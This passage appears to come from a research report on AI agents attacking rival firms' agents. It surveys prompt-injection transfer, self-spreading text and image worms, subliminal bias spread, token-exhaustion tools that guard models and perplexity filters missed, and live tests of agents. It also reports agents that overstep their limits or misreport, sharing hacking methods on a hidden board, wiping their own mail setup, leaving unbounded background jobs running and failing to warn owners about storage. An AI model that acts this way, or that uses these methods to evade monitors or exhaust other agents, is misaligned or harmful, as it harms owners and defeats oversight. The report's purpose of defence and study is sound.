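Defenders can also learn from earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues had Opus attack all three models in three scenarios, first with defenders that forgot each round and then with defenders that remembered the conversation. Memory cut the success rate from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54). When they also told the attacker that the defender would remember, the rate was 14.8% (8 of 54). These results seem to conflict with the view of Hagendorff and colleagues that a shared conversation gives an attacker more room for persuasion, but the breakdown by scenario helps explain them. Memory reduced the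 number of successful attacks by 14, and 12 of those were in the scenario where the defender extracts action items from meeting notes. It made little difference in the password scenario and none in the one with forged review scores. Memory may help a defender detect repeated attempts to get the same thing, but it can't help one that accepts the first lie. It also helps only if the defender can link the attempts to the same party, which Alder could prevent by writing from a new account.

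### Whether an attack works on another model

Jain and colleagues tested how well finished attacks work when reused, which matters to an attacker that can't practise on its actual target. They replayed the exact messages from 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models. The replayed attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials on the other two.

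The average for other models combines very different results, depending on which model an attack had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Human contestants' attacks show the same pattern on a larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition to plant instructions in what agents read, and a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. A possible explanation, according to the report, is that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit something basic in how models follow instructions,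 while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks.

Attacks that beat a strong model don't always work on weaker ones. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate in Security Arena, but the attacks that had beaten it worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5 of 36 trials and on Gemini in 3 of 36. This may be because so many of its failures involved the password, which the other two rarely revealed.

Alder would do best to rehearse on the model that Birch uses or, if it doesn't know which one that is, on the most resistant model it can find. Either way, it should expect a fair number of failures, particularly since the replays used the same scenario, while Alder would have to guess at Birch's instructions.

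### Instructions and harnesses as defences

Birch can't retrain the model it rents, but it can change the instructions and the harness. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph about provenance (where each piece of text comes from) to the defender's instructions. They warned the defender that an addendum or outside certification might be an injection, and told it to trust the original material if a later part contradicted it. Over six scenarios with Opus as the attacker, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. This was a harder test than replaying old attacks, because the attacker wrote its messages live and had 15 rounds to find a way around the paragraph.

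The benefit varied by scenario. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the conference scenario and from 10 of 45 to none in the game shop, where the attacks relied on invented authority. The password leaked in 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph, which is unsurprising because a warning about contradictory additions does not address careless explanations. The improvements in the other three scenarios could be due to chance.

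Such a rule could also do harm. If the hospital group corrected its tender documents on Wednesday, a bidding agent that distrusted later additions might price the wrong contract. In a small test on ordinary requests, a judge found 23 of 30 answers helpful with the paragraph and 22 of 30 without it. That is somewhat reassuring, but 30 answers on ten topics are too few to reveal a modest drop in helpfulness.

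Hagendorff and colleagues similarly attached to every incoming message a fixed reminder to refuse if any earlier message had pushed towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. They did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less useful.

A public competition that Jain and colleagues ran in March and April 2026 shows how much the harness as a whole matters. Teams submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending harnesses, all running on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. The organisers then ran 18,422 battles on scenarios the teams had not seen. Two defending harnesses often crashed. Against the others, attackers succeeded in between 8.5% and 32.2% of battles, depending on the harness. The organisers' own basic defending harness lost 29.6% of its battles. The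 success rates of the best and worst attacking harnesses differed by 23 percentage points.

Better protection didn't seem to make the harnesses much less useful. The team whose harness lost 8.5% of its battles handled 97.8% of ordinary requests at the first attempt, compared with 97.1% for the basic harness, and there was almost no correlation between security and usefulness across the teams. However, the ordinary requests came from other scenarios and may have been run on earlier versions of the harnesses. All these measures leave the model to decide which text to trust, whereas the architectural defences discussed later in this report try to separate instructions from outside text by design.

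### People paid to attack

In both experiments the researchers told the attackers to attack. The attackers had no business of their own and nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. The defenders had no real tools, so when one wrote that a door was unlocked or a purchase approved, nothing happened. The experiments therefore measure whether one model can break another when told to, not whether an agent with a contract to win would choose to do so or whether the attempt would be worthwhile.

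Competitions between human attackers add a financial incentive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 models and equipped with simulated tools, for a prize pool of $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the contestants targeted. Measured per user session, the success rate was 5.7% when contestants wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. Business competitors would often have only the indirect route, which succeeded nearly five times as often.

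The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks from the contest and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One try produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten tries brought most models close to 100%.

In the later competition on planted instructions, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The goal was harder than in 2025, because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and leave it out of its final answer to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too the choice of denominator matters, because contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

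The prizes rewarded people for breaking a model, not for beating a competitor whose agent used it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent contest that is closer to real conditions in one respect, because its targets are production agent harnesses, the software that companies deploy. Contestants in this three-week bug bounty attack the harnesses by planting instructions in outside material.

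### Newer targets and stronger attackers

By the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1% of the human contestants' attacks collected in the competition on planted instructions worked against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). But this test used old attacks, and such tests have misled people before. The paper also describes how, in 2025, another team took twelve published defences with attack success rates near zero and raised the rates for most of them above 90% by letting the attacker adapt.

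Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger adaptive attacker, in which several teams of agents search for a text that will make the target obey. Each team starts with a different strategy. The agents test their ideas on the target, post notes on a shared board and can look up the best attempts so far. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the planted text has to make the target record some health measurements instead. An attack succeeds only if the target calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

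This attacker could still get every tested model to follow planted instructions, including models that had done well in the public competition. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run, resisted poorly despite scoring well on tests of ability. All the targets did markedly worse when a more capable model powered the attacker. This comparison is better evidence for the worry about "alignment regression" than the 2025 study, because it varies the attacker's strength directly.

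The test deliberately used harmless goals to separate a model's ability to ignore outside instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. This also makes the attacker's task easier, since the target has less reason to refuse. Kurakin and colleagues also turned off the Gemini models' usual protections, so a deployed product might resist attacks better. But harmless-looking goals are realistic for rivals. A model trained to watch for theft and sabotage would not flag an instruction to submit a bid on Monday, yet following it would lose Birch the contract.

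Developers now use attacking models to strengthen their own. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at OpenAI through self-play and used it to train GPT-5.6, which they call the company's most robust model against prompt injection to date. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response, then drops what fails and pursues what works. A rival's agent would attack in much the same way. In Go, nine rounds of this kind of training stopped the known attacks but not a newly trained adversary. GPT-Red can try far more varied attacks than a Go board allows, but so can anyone who attacks the finished model.

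## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

The attackers described so far had to work on each target separately. Some inputs remove that need because they make an agent both misbehave and pass the same input on to other agents. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and these inputs are worms made of text or pixels.

Agents can carry such a worm because they store what they read and reuse it in what they write. It could therefore spread from Birch's agent to its haulier's agent and beyond, even though Alder had compromised only one agent. But at every step the message would have to stay in the agent's memory, reappear in its outgoing mail and work on the next agent that reads it.

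### One image in a crowd of agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of spread among agents that could read images as well as text. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. Each had an invented personality, a record of its last few exchanges and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the agents were paired at random. One agent in each pair wrote a short plan, retrieved the image from its album that best matched the plan, and sent that image to its partner with a question. The partner answered and saved the image in its own album, deleting the oldest one if the album was full.

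The attack was a single picture with small changes to its pixels, in some versions only along the border. Gu and colleagues tuned these changes on 512 recorded exchanges until the album search retrieved the picture regardless of the plan's content and both agents produced a particular harmful text when they saw it. A questioner always sends the image it retrieves, so the agents needed no persuading to spread the picture.

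With 256 agents and the picture in one album, about 90% of the agents had produced the harmful text at least once by the 16th round, and more than 99% by the 24th. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them in 32 rounds. In the largest run, with a million agents, almost all had misbehaved before the 32nd round, but Gu and colleagues had started that run with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation. Their claim that one compromised agent can compromise a million therefore rests on the smaller runs and a mathematical model.

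### The infection equation

The model follows *c*, the share of agents that carry the picture. Let *β* be the chance that a questioner with the picture passes it to a partner without it, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album. A conversation can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the picture, which has probability *c*, and the partner does not, which has probability 1 − *c*. There are half as many conversations as agents, so for a large population the share of carriers changes at the rate

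dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the new carriers and the second is the recoveries. A carrier misbehaves with probability *α*, so the share of misbehaving agents is *αc*. The difference between carrying and misbehaving explains some failed runs, in which a very slightly altered picture kept spreading but its carriers stopped producing the exact harmful text.

If every contact passes the picture on and no agent ever loses it (*β* = 1, *γ* = 0), the picture spreads from one of *N* agents to half of them in 2 ln *N* rounds. That is about 28 rounds for a million agents and only 14 more for a billion. The equation slightly underestimates the time because it treats growth as continuous. Applying the same assumptions one round at a time gives 34 rounds for a million agents, but the time still grows only with the logarithm of the population.

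Now suppose carriers lose the picture in a fifth of rounds (*γ* = 0.2). Growth stops when new carriers balance recoveries, which happens when (1 − *c*)/2 = 0.2. The share of carriers then settles at 60%, however many there were at the start. In general, it settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*.

The attack dies out if *γ* is at least *β*/2. While the picture is rare, nearly every partner lacks it, and a carrier is the questioner in half of its conversations. Each carrier therefore creates *β*/2 new carriers per round on average. It remains a carrier for an average of 1/*γ* rounds, so it creates *β*/(2*γ*) new carriers in total, or 2.5 in the example with 60%. If each carrier creates at most one new carrier, the share of carriers shrinks to zero. A defender can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every transmission.

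Gu and colleagues proposed no practical defence that meets this condition. Cutting the album from ten images to two makes agents lose the picture sooner, but in one version of the attack it only reduced the share of agents misbehaving in the 16th round from 78% to 54%.

The simulation also favoured the attacker. Every agent exchanged a picture with a random partner in every round, which few businesses would allow. When half the agents ran on a second model, InstructBLIP, nearly all of them still became infected, but Gu and colleagues had tuned the picture against both models. No agent became infected when they planted written instructions instead of a tuned picture.

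### Text that copies itself

Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that text injections could spread between agents. The injection told an agent to carry out a harmful task and to include the injection in its message to the next agent. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) compares this spread to an epidemic, in which each compromised agent infects others through routine messages. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-4o ignored 66% of the attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, but it carried out the attack more precisely when it did comply. Text injections may have failed in *Agent Smith* because its models didn't follow instructions well enough to copy the injection faithfully.

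Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm for email assistants and called it Morris II, after an internet worm of 1988. These assistants store incoming mail and look up old messages when they draft replies, so a poisoned message can reappear in a later draft, along with private details from the mailbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the rate at which the message both copied itself and carried out its harmful action stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests were controlled, and according to the paper, nobody had observed the worm on public email systems.

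By 2026, researchers had moved on to agents with longer-lasting memories and more control over their computers. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, a popular harness that stores an agent's personality and aims in a file, which it adds to the model's instructions whenever the agent wakes. The agent can edit this file, and a worm that gets into it is reloaded each time with the authority of the agent's own instructions. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw agents that exploits such files, along with the agents' freedom to run commands and install unvetted add-ons. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adds that permission to read can be more dangerous for an agent than permission to write. Traditional security focuses more on who can change a file, but an agent may follow instructions in a file it has only read.

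### Persuasion, and a warning that stopped it

In those attacks, the software often does the copying. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could instead persuade other agents to adopt an idea and spread it. Another language model wrote candidate messages, and over several generations the researchers kept the ones that spread best and varied them.

In one experiment, researchers put six coding agents on a shared project, gave one of them an ideology to spread, and let it only send messages. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread widely among agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, which stopped their assigned work to plan software for whale research. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. On Gemini, agents that had adopted the ideology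 often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not, so an attack that spreads by persuasion can turn a firm's own agents against each other. But seriously harmful actions were rare, and spread dropped sharply when the first agent could reach only one colleague and had to rely on it to tell the rest.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages over ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The attack was a message with a request, such as to save a text file advertising a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files, and an instruction to pass the request on. A newly infected agent that had copied the text into its personality file infected its next partner 55% of the time. If it had saved the text elsewhere, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never brought the subject up. By Papadopoulos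 and colleagues' rule of thumb, an attack grows if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting, so two meetings are enough at a rate of 55%.

A model's general ability did not predict its resistance well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and warned its partners, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread attacks less than idle ones, often because their tasks distracted them.

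The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's personality file that warned about self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request it was also asked to pass on. The paragraph stopped the spread completely in the main tests, and some warned agents persuaded infected partners to clean up their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that would get around the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, no message had spread beyond the first agent it reached.

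The warning in Security Arena cut successful attacks by only about a third. Warnings probably work better against a persuasive worm because it has to include a request to pass it on, which makes it easier to recognize. A forged review score or an inflated energy price contains no such request. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated jailbreak might defeat their warning, but they consider the present risk limited and easy to reduce.

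Other defences work on the system around the agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four such defences together reduced the success rate of injections in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. If these rates were *β* in Gu and colleagues' model, agents would need to recover in only 2.1% of rounds, rather than 15.6%, for an attack to die out. The comparison is loose because the rates cover 14 kinds of injection, including some that don't spread, but it illustrates how an imperfect defence can end an outbreak.

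### Spread without a visible message

A warning helps little if the message contains nothing suspicious. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied *subliminal prompting*, in which seemingly unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find ones that made it more likely to name a certain animal. The number 613, for example, made it favour lions. They then told the first of six agents to love such a number and to spread that love down the chain, and asked every agent for its favourite animal.

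All six agents named the lion more often than the model normally did, even though the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned it. The effect weakened with each step away from the first agent. Conversations about random numbers could also raise the rate, so comparing the agents only with the model's normal rate would overstate the effect of the chosen numbers. In a second test, a number chosen to make agents less accurate on questions about common misconceptions sometimes had that effect on later agents.

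Anderson's August 2026 post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that such associations would be much harder to filter than an explicit request. They also give an attacker much less control. The link between a number and an animal is specific to one model, so agents running on another model might pass the number along without being affected by it. Making an agent fonder of lions is also very different from making it submit a bid late. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaced "Viral Misalignment" in its subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the evidence better.

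Bad behaviour can also spread without anyone designing a message to spread it. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during security tests shared methods on a hidden message board, and how one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. But he thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

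### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and researchers could then look for self-spreading messages outside the laboratory. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-like platform where agents create forums, post and comment. It soon had over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), though far fewer posted.

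The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from the first two and a half weeks. The model classed 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in a category for manipulative rhetoric, which the firm concedes may be too broad. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48%, were explicitly malicious. They included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) reports a much higher share of adversarial content, 12.8% of 370,737 posts, but it used a different classifier. A third of the posts in that collection were exact duplicates. These figures don't measure how many agents obeyed the posts.

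Nobody knows how many of the malicious posts came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but 10a Labs found that people could easily post through agent accounts. One spam campaign produced about 5,000 posts in a minute. 10a Labs also cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence, and notes that people write the files that give even genuine agents their beliefs and posting rules. The firm argues that a post is equally dangerous to a reader whoever wrote it. That is true for an agent reading the post, but uncertainty about who wrote the posts makes Moltbook weak evidence that agents choose to attack each other.

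Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for messages that spread themselves. They started with 1.4 million posts up to the middle of March, removed a spam campaign that made up half of them, and narrowed the rest with keywords and a language-model judge. About 2,000 posts by some 400 authors appeared to be attempts. None led to a clear chain of infection from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt was a request that agents post in a certain forum, save the request in their memory and repeat it in future posts. Seven accounts with nearly identical timing wrote most of the posts. A few other agents complied, but activity died down soon after the seven accounts stopped.

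The partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion whose installation command overwrote an agent's personality file. Its posts continued briefly after the main account slowed down, but people were also sharing it, and fewer than ten posts with the command came from other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found similar obstacles in a private copy of Moltbook, where agents distrusted public posts and unrelated content diluted the message. They achieved moderate spread only with a script that rewrote the personality file directly, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus.

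### Whether a competitor would use one

Alder has little reason to release a worm if its agent can already write to Birch's. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise argue that, in current systems, spreading helps only when the attacker can't reach the target directly. On an open network such as Moltbook, flooding the site with posts may be simpler. A worm becomes more useful if the lowest price is available only to an agent inside Birch that never reads outside messages. The bidding agent would then have to pass the attack to that agent, and the coding experiment suggests that this second step would often fail.

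A worm might also infect Alder's own agents. In Gu and colleagues' model, the final share of carriers doesn't depend on where the attack started. If Alder's and Birch's agents run on the same AI model and deal with the same hauliers, they are equally likely to become carriers, and a third bidder would benefit. Alder couldn't easily stop the attack once a large share of agents carried it, because someone would have to reset most of them at nearly the same time.

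Alder could try to protect its own agents first by adding a warning to their instructions or running them on a model that resists the attack, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in tests where GPT-5.4 failed to. Such a difference in resistance would make a worm useful against a competitor. But Birch could add the same warning within minutes of learning about the attack, and every agent that received the worm would have a copy that might help investigators trace it.

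A worm could also spread through every agent but harm only Birch's. Gu and colleagues distinguish between carrying an attack and misbehaving because of it, which shows that this is possible in principle. If the worm is text, though, its conditions for causing harm might change as agents pass it on. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message that began as praise for American technological dominance ended up as concern for the Linux system the agents were running on. Exact copying reduces this drift but also makes the worm easier to recognise.

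A worm makes more sense for an attacker who has no agents of their own at risk, or who wants to stop a whole market by keeping its agents too busy repeating a message to work. It also suits advertisers and recruiters, who lose nothing when the message returns to their own agents. The forum request and the mock religion on Moltbook were both attempts to recruit.

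## Using up a rival agent's tokens, time and storage

A worm that keeps agents repeating a message harms them by using up their time and tokens. An attacker can do the same to a single agent with requests that break no rule and contain nothing false. The tactic also works without language models. Some trading algorithms flood an exchange with orders to slow their rivals, and some websites trap crawlers in endless pages. Claude agents did it to each other by accident when they flooded a shared job queue. But agents that run on language models take unusually little effort to exhaust because of how they keep track of a conversation.

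### Why long conversations cost so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the harness sends it the whole history again, including every earlier message and tool result. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and so on. After *n* turns it has read

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. That is 15,000 tokens for five turns and 1,275,000 for fifty, so ten times as many turns cost 85 times as much. At $3 per million input tokens, a price chosen only for illustration, the five turns cost 4.5 cents and the fifty cost $3.83.

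Many providers cache their computations for the part of the text that hasn't changed since the last call, and charge less for reusing them. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the five turns cost 1.8 cents and the fifty cost 52 cents, or 29 times as much. Caching makes long conversations much cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Going from 50 turns to 500 would multiply it by 75. The discount applies only if the beginning of the text stays the same and the provider still has it cached. If a firm's daily allowance is set in tokens rather than dollars, caching may not help the firm at all.

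The earlier laundry tender example assumed that Birch's agent used 10,000 tokens on each of Alder's questions, however many had come before, so Alder needed 171 questions to use up 1.71 million tokens. If Birch's agent keeps every question, attachment and answer in its history, the first question uses 10,000 tokens, the second 20,000 and the eighteenth 180,000, so 18 questions use the same total. Alder's agent would use only 9,000 tokens on them, a ratio of one to 190 instead of one to twenty.

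Birch could avoid most of this by starting a new conversation for each question or by having the harness summarise old messages. But summaries also use tokens, and they may leave out a detail that Birch needs for its bid.

Tool results cause the same problem. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. A harness may check whether a tool is allowed to run but then keep whatever the tool returns, so the owner pays for that text again at every later step. The paper recommends limiting how much returned text can enter the history and how much it can cost from then on. A scan of existing agent software found few visible safeguards of this kind.

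### A tool that keeps asking for another call

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes an agent waste tokens without spoiling its work. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a program to describe its functions to a language model. The researchers assumed that the attacker runs one such tool, which the agent would use even without the attack. They left the tool's function and final result unchanged and altered only the text the agent reads, such as descriptions and progress messages.

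When the agent called the altered tool, the tool returned a message saying that the job was still in progress and another call was needed. The agent had to write a long piece of filler into each call. After a set number of calls, the tool returned the correct result. The attacker used an ordinary program to send a few short, fixed messages, while the victim's model had to generate thousands of tokens per call.

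The researchers then used a language model to make small changes to the tool's wording, and a search to keep the versions that produced longer runs. With Qwen-3-32B, for example, the optimised version produced both a long run and a correct answer in 80.5% of queries on the first benchmark, compared with 51.3% for a hand-written version.

They tested six models on 261 queries from the ToolBench benchmark and 203 from the BFCL benchmark. All were simple tasks that needed one tool. The table shows the average number of tokens the models generated per query.

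| Model | ToolBench, honest tool | ToolBench, altered tool | BFCL, honest tool | BFCL, altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 195 | 77,052 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 770 | 67,585 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 389 | 67,656 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 87 | 57,255 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 157 | 68,464 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 950 | 90,298 |

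The increase in tokens ranged from 65 times for Seed-32B on ToolBench to 658 times for Mistral Large on BFCL. Mistral Large's increase was so large mainly because it wrote only 87 tokens per query with the honest tool. With the altered tool, every model wrote between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens per query, and Mistral Large wrote the fewest.

Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the long calls and still answered correctly. The attack succeeded in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. With unaltered tools, the agents answered 84% to 100% of queries correctly. The altered tool therefore probably caused some wrong answers, but most owners would have seen a normal result and a much larger bill.

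The bill would be larger than these figures suggest, because they leave out the history that the harness resends with each call. The attack was set up for about six calls per query. If an agent writes 11,000 tokens in each of six calls, it produces 66,000 tokens of output. It also has to reread 11,000 tokens on the second call, 22,000 on the third, and so on, up to all 66,000 before its final answer, which adds 231,000 tokens of input. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and caching would reduce the cost further.

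The attack also slowed other work on the same machines. On a server with eight graphics processors, a separate, harmless job ran at roughly half its normal speed during the attack. If a firm runs its own model, an attack on one of its agents would therefore delay the others too. The attack increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560.

### Why the filters missed it

Zhou and colleagues tested several common defences. One measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They set the threshold using the descriptions of honest tools, and the attack scored well below it. They also asked the models to check their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and used two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, to review the full record of each run. These monitors flagged the attack in under 3% of cases, but they often caught an older attack, Overthink, which distracts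 a model with irrelevant puzzles.

The monitors missed the altered tool because nothing in the record was dangerous or off topic, and each long call looked like a required step. A monitor that compared token use with the tool's usual level might have done much better, since even the model that used the most tokens averaged under 1,300 per query with unaltered tools. The researchers recommend such baselines but did not test one.

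Hard limits on tokens or tool calls limited how much the agent consumed but didn't reliably stop the attack. It still used up as much of the allowance as it could, and with most models the agent still finished its task.

These experiments ran in a simulator with placeholder tool results, and none of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026. The results don't show how often the attack would work on a commercial agent with more tools to choose from. An attacker would also have to get the victim to use its tool. Alder might offer a free energy-price service, for example, and hope that Birch's agent picks it.

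Even then, with a correct price, Birch would lose the contract only if its agent ran out of tokens or time. Each look-up would use 297,000 tokens, input and output combined, so the sixth would leave the agent too few for the bid. A competitor would therefore want the agent to hit its limit before Friday, while someone who only wanted to run up Birch's bill would want it never to reach that limit.

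### An instruction that blocks a whole group

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks, combines resource denial with the kind of spread described in the previous section. The attack is an instruction that makes an agent repeat the instruction as its reply. The agent then reads its own reply and repeats it again, so it never returns to its work. Any other agent that receives the reply can get stuck in the same way.

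The researchers planted the instruction in one randomly chosen agent and measured the share of the group that became stuck. They used two frameworks for building groups of agents, AutoGen and Camel, with four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When groups of three, five or ten agents shared one conversation, CORBA blocked 22% to 100% of the agents.

The copying mechanism made little difference in the smaller groups. Zhou and colleagues compared CORBA with an ordinary injection that told agents to repeat an action many times and ask others to do the same. Averaged over the models and frameworks, CORBA blocked 80% of agents in groups of three and 72% in groups of five, while the ordinary injection blocked 83% and 74%. CORBA had a clear lead only in groups of ten, where it blocked 61% of agents compared with 47% for the ordinary injection.

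Copying mattered much more when agents could write only to their neighbours. The researchers tested five network shapes, and the table gives the range across the four models.

| Network | Share of agents CORBA blocked |
|---|---|
| Star, in which all agents connect to one hub | 92–98% |
| Ring | 85–98% |
| Chain | 78–88% |
| Tree | 57–92% |
| Random connections | 67–75% |

The ordinary injection blocked between 32% and 82% of agents in these networks and did worse than CORBA in every combination of model and network shape. CORBA reached its peak in about four turns in a star network and in four to eight turns in the others. That speed is a problem for the many firms that route all their agents' messages through one coordinator, as a star network does.

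Safety monitors again had trouble. A monitor running on GPT-4o caught less than a quarter of the attacks, and the instruction's perplexity was almost the same as that of normal text. But the researchers had asked the monitor to look for hazards such as violence, not for waste. A simple program that counts identical messages would probably catch a repetitive attack. In *Mind Viruses*, warning agents to refuse any request they were also asked to pass on stopped the persuasive worms. The same warning might work against CORBA, though nobody seems to have tried it.

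*CORBA* measured how many agents stopped working and how fast, but not how many tokens they used, so its claim that the attack drains computing resources is inferred from how the attack works. The models it tested are also old by 2026 standards.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

Simulations don't show how agents behave when they have real accounts and people keep bothering them. In the February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, access to Discord, and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all with the OpenClaw harness. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

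The team deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to such agents. They were looking for weaknesses, not estimating how common weaknesses are, so the cases don't provide a success rate.

In four attempts, a researcher who did not own the agents tried to trap them in endless work:

- Asked to watch its files until nothing changed, an agent named Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
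- Asked to keep updating a file and monitoring it, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the set-up was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- Asked to answer each other's messages with a comment and another question, Ash and Flux kept going and designed a protocol for working together.

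The February version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says that the last exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but the project's website now says that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their own scheduled jobs. The shorter figure is probably right, because the project's *Suggestions* page collects corrections proposed after checks against the original logs.

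In either case, the attacker had to do little. The altered tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* made an agent write about 60,000 tokens for a single query. The background programs may be the more serious finding, because a brief request left them running on the owner's machine after the agent had stopped monitoring them.

The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in a loop, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. A rival could benefit from that kind of reaction, since it takes a healthy agent offline.

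### Full mailboxes and broken tools

Storage was easier to exhaust than tokens. A researcher asked the two Claude agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every message. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the email server stopped working. The agents never told their owner that storage was running low. Each agent had 20 gigabytes of disk space, so the cause was probably a smaller limit in the mail system.

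Some agents also damaged their own ability to work. Ash agreed to keep a stranger's secret, had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, and eventually wiped its own email set-up. The secret remained in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. Later, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post. He rejected every remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the server and stop answering other people. Its owner reversed this with a single message. Neither attack required much computing power, because the agent cut off its own service.

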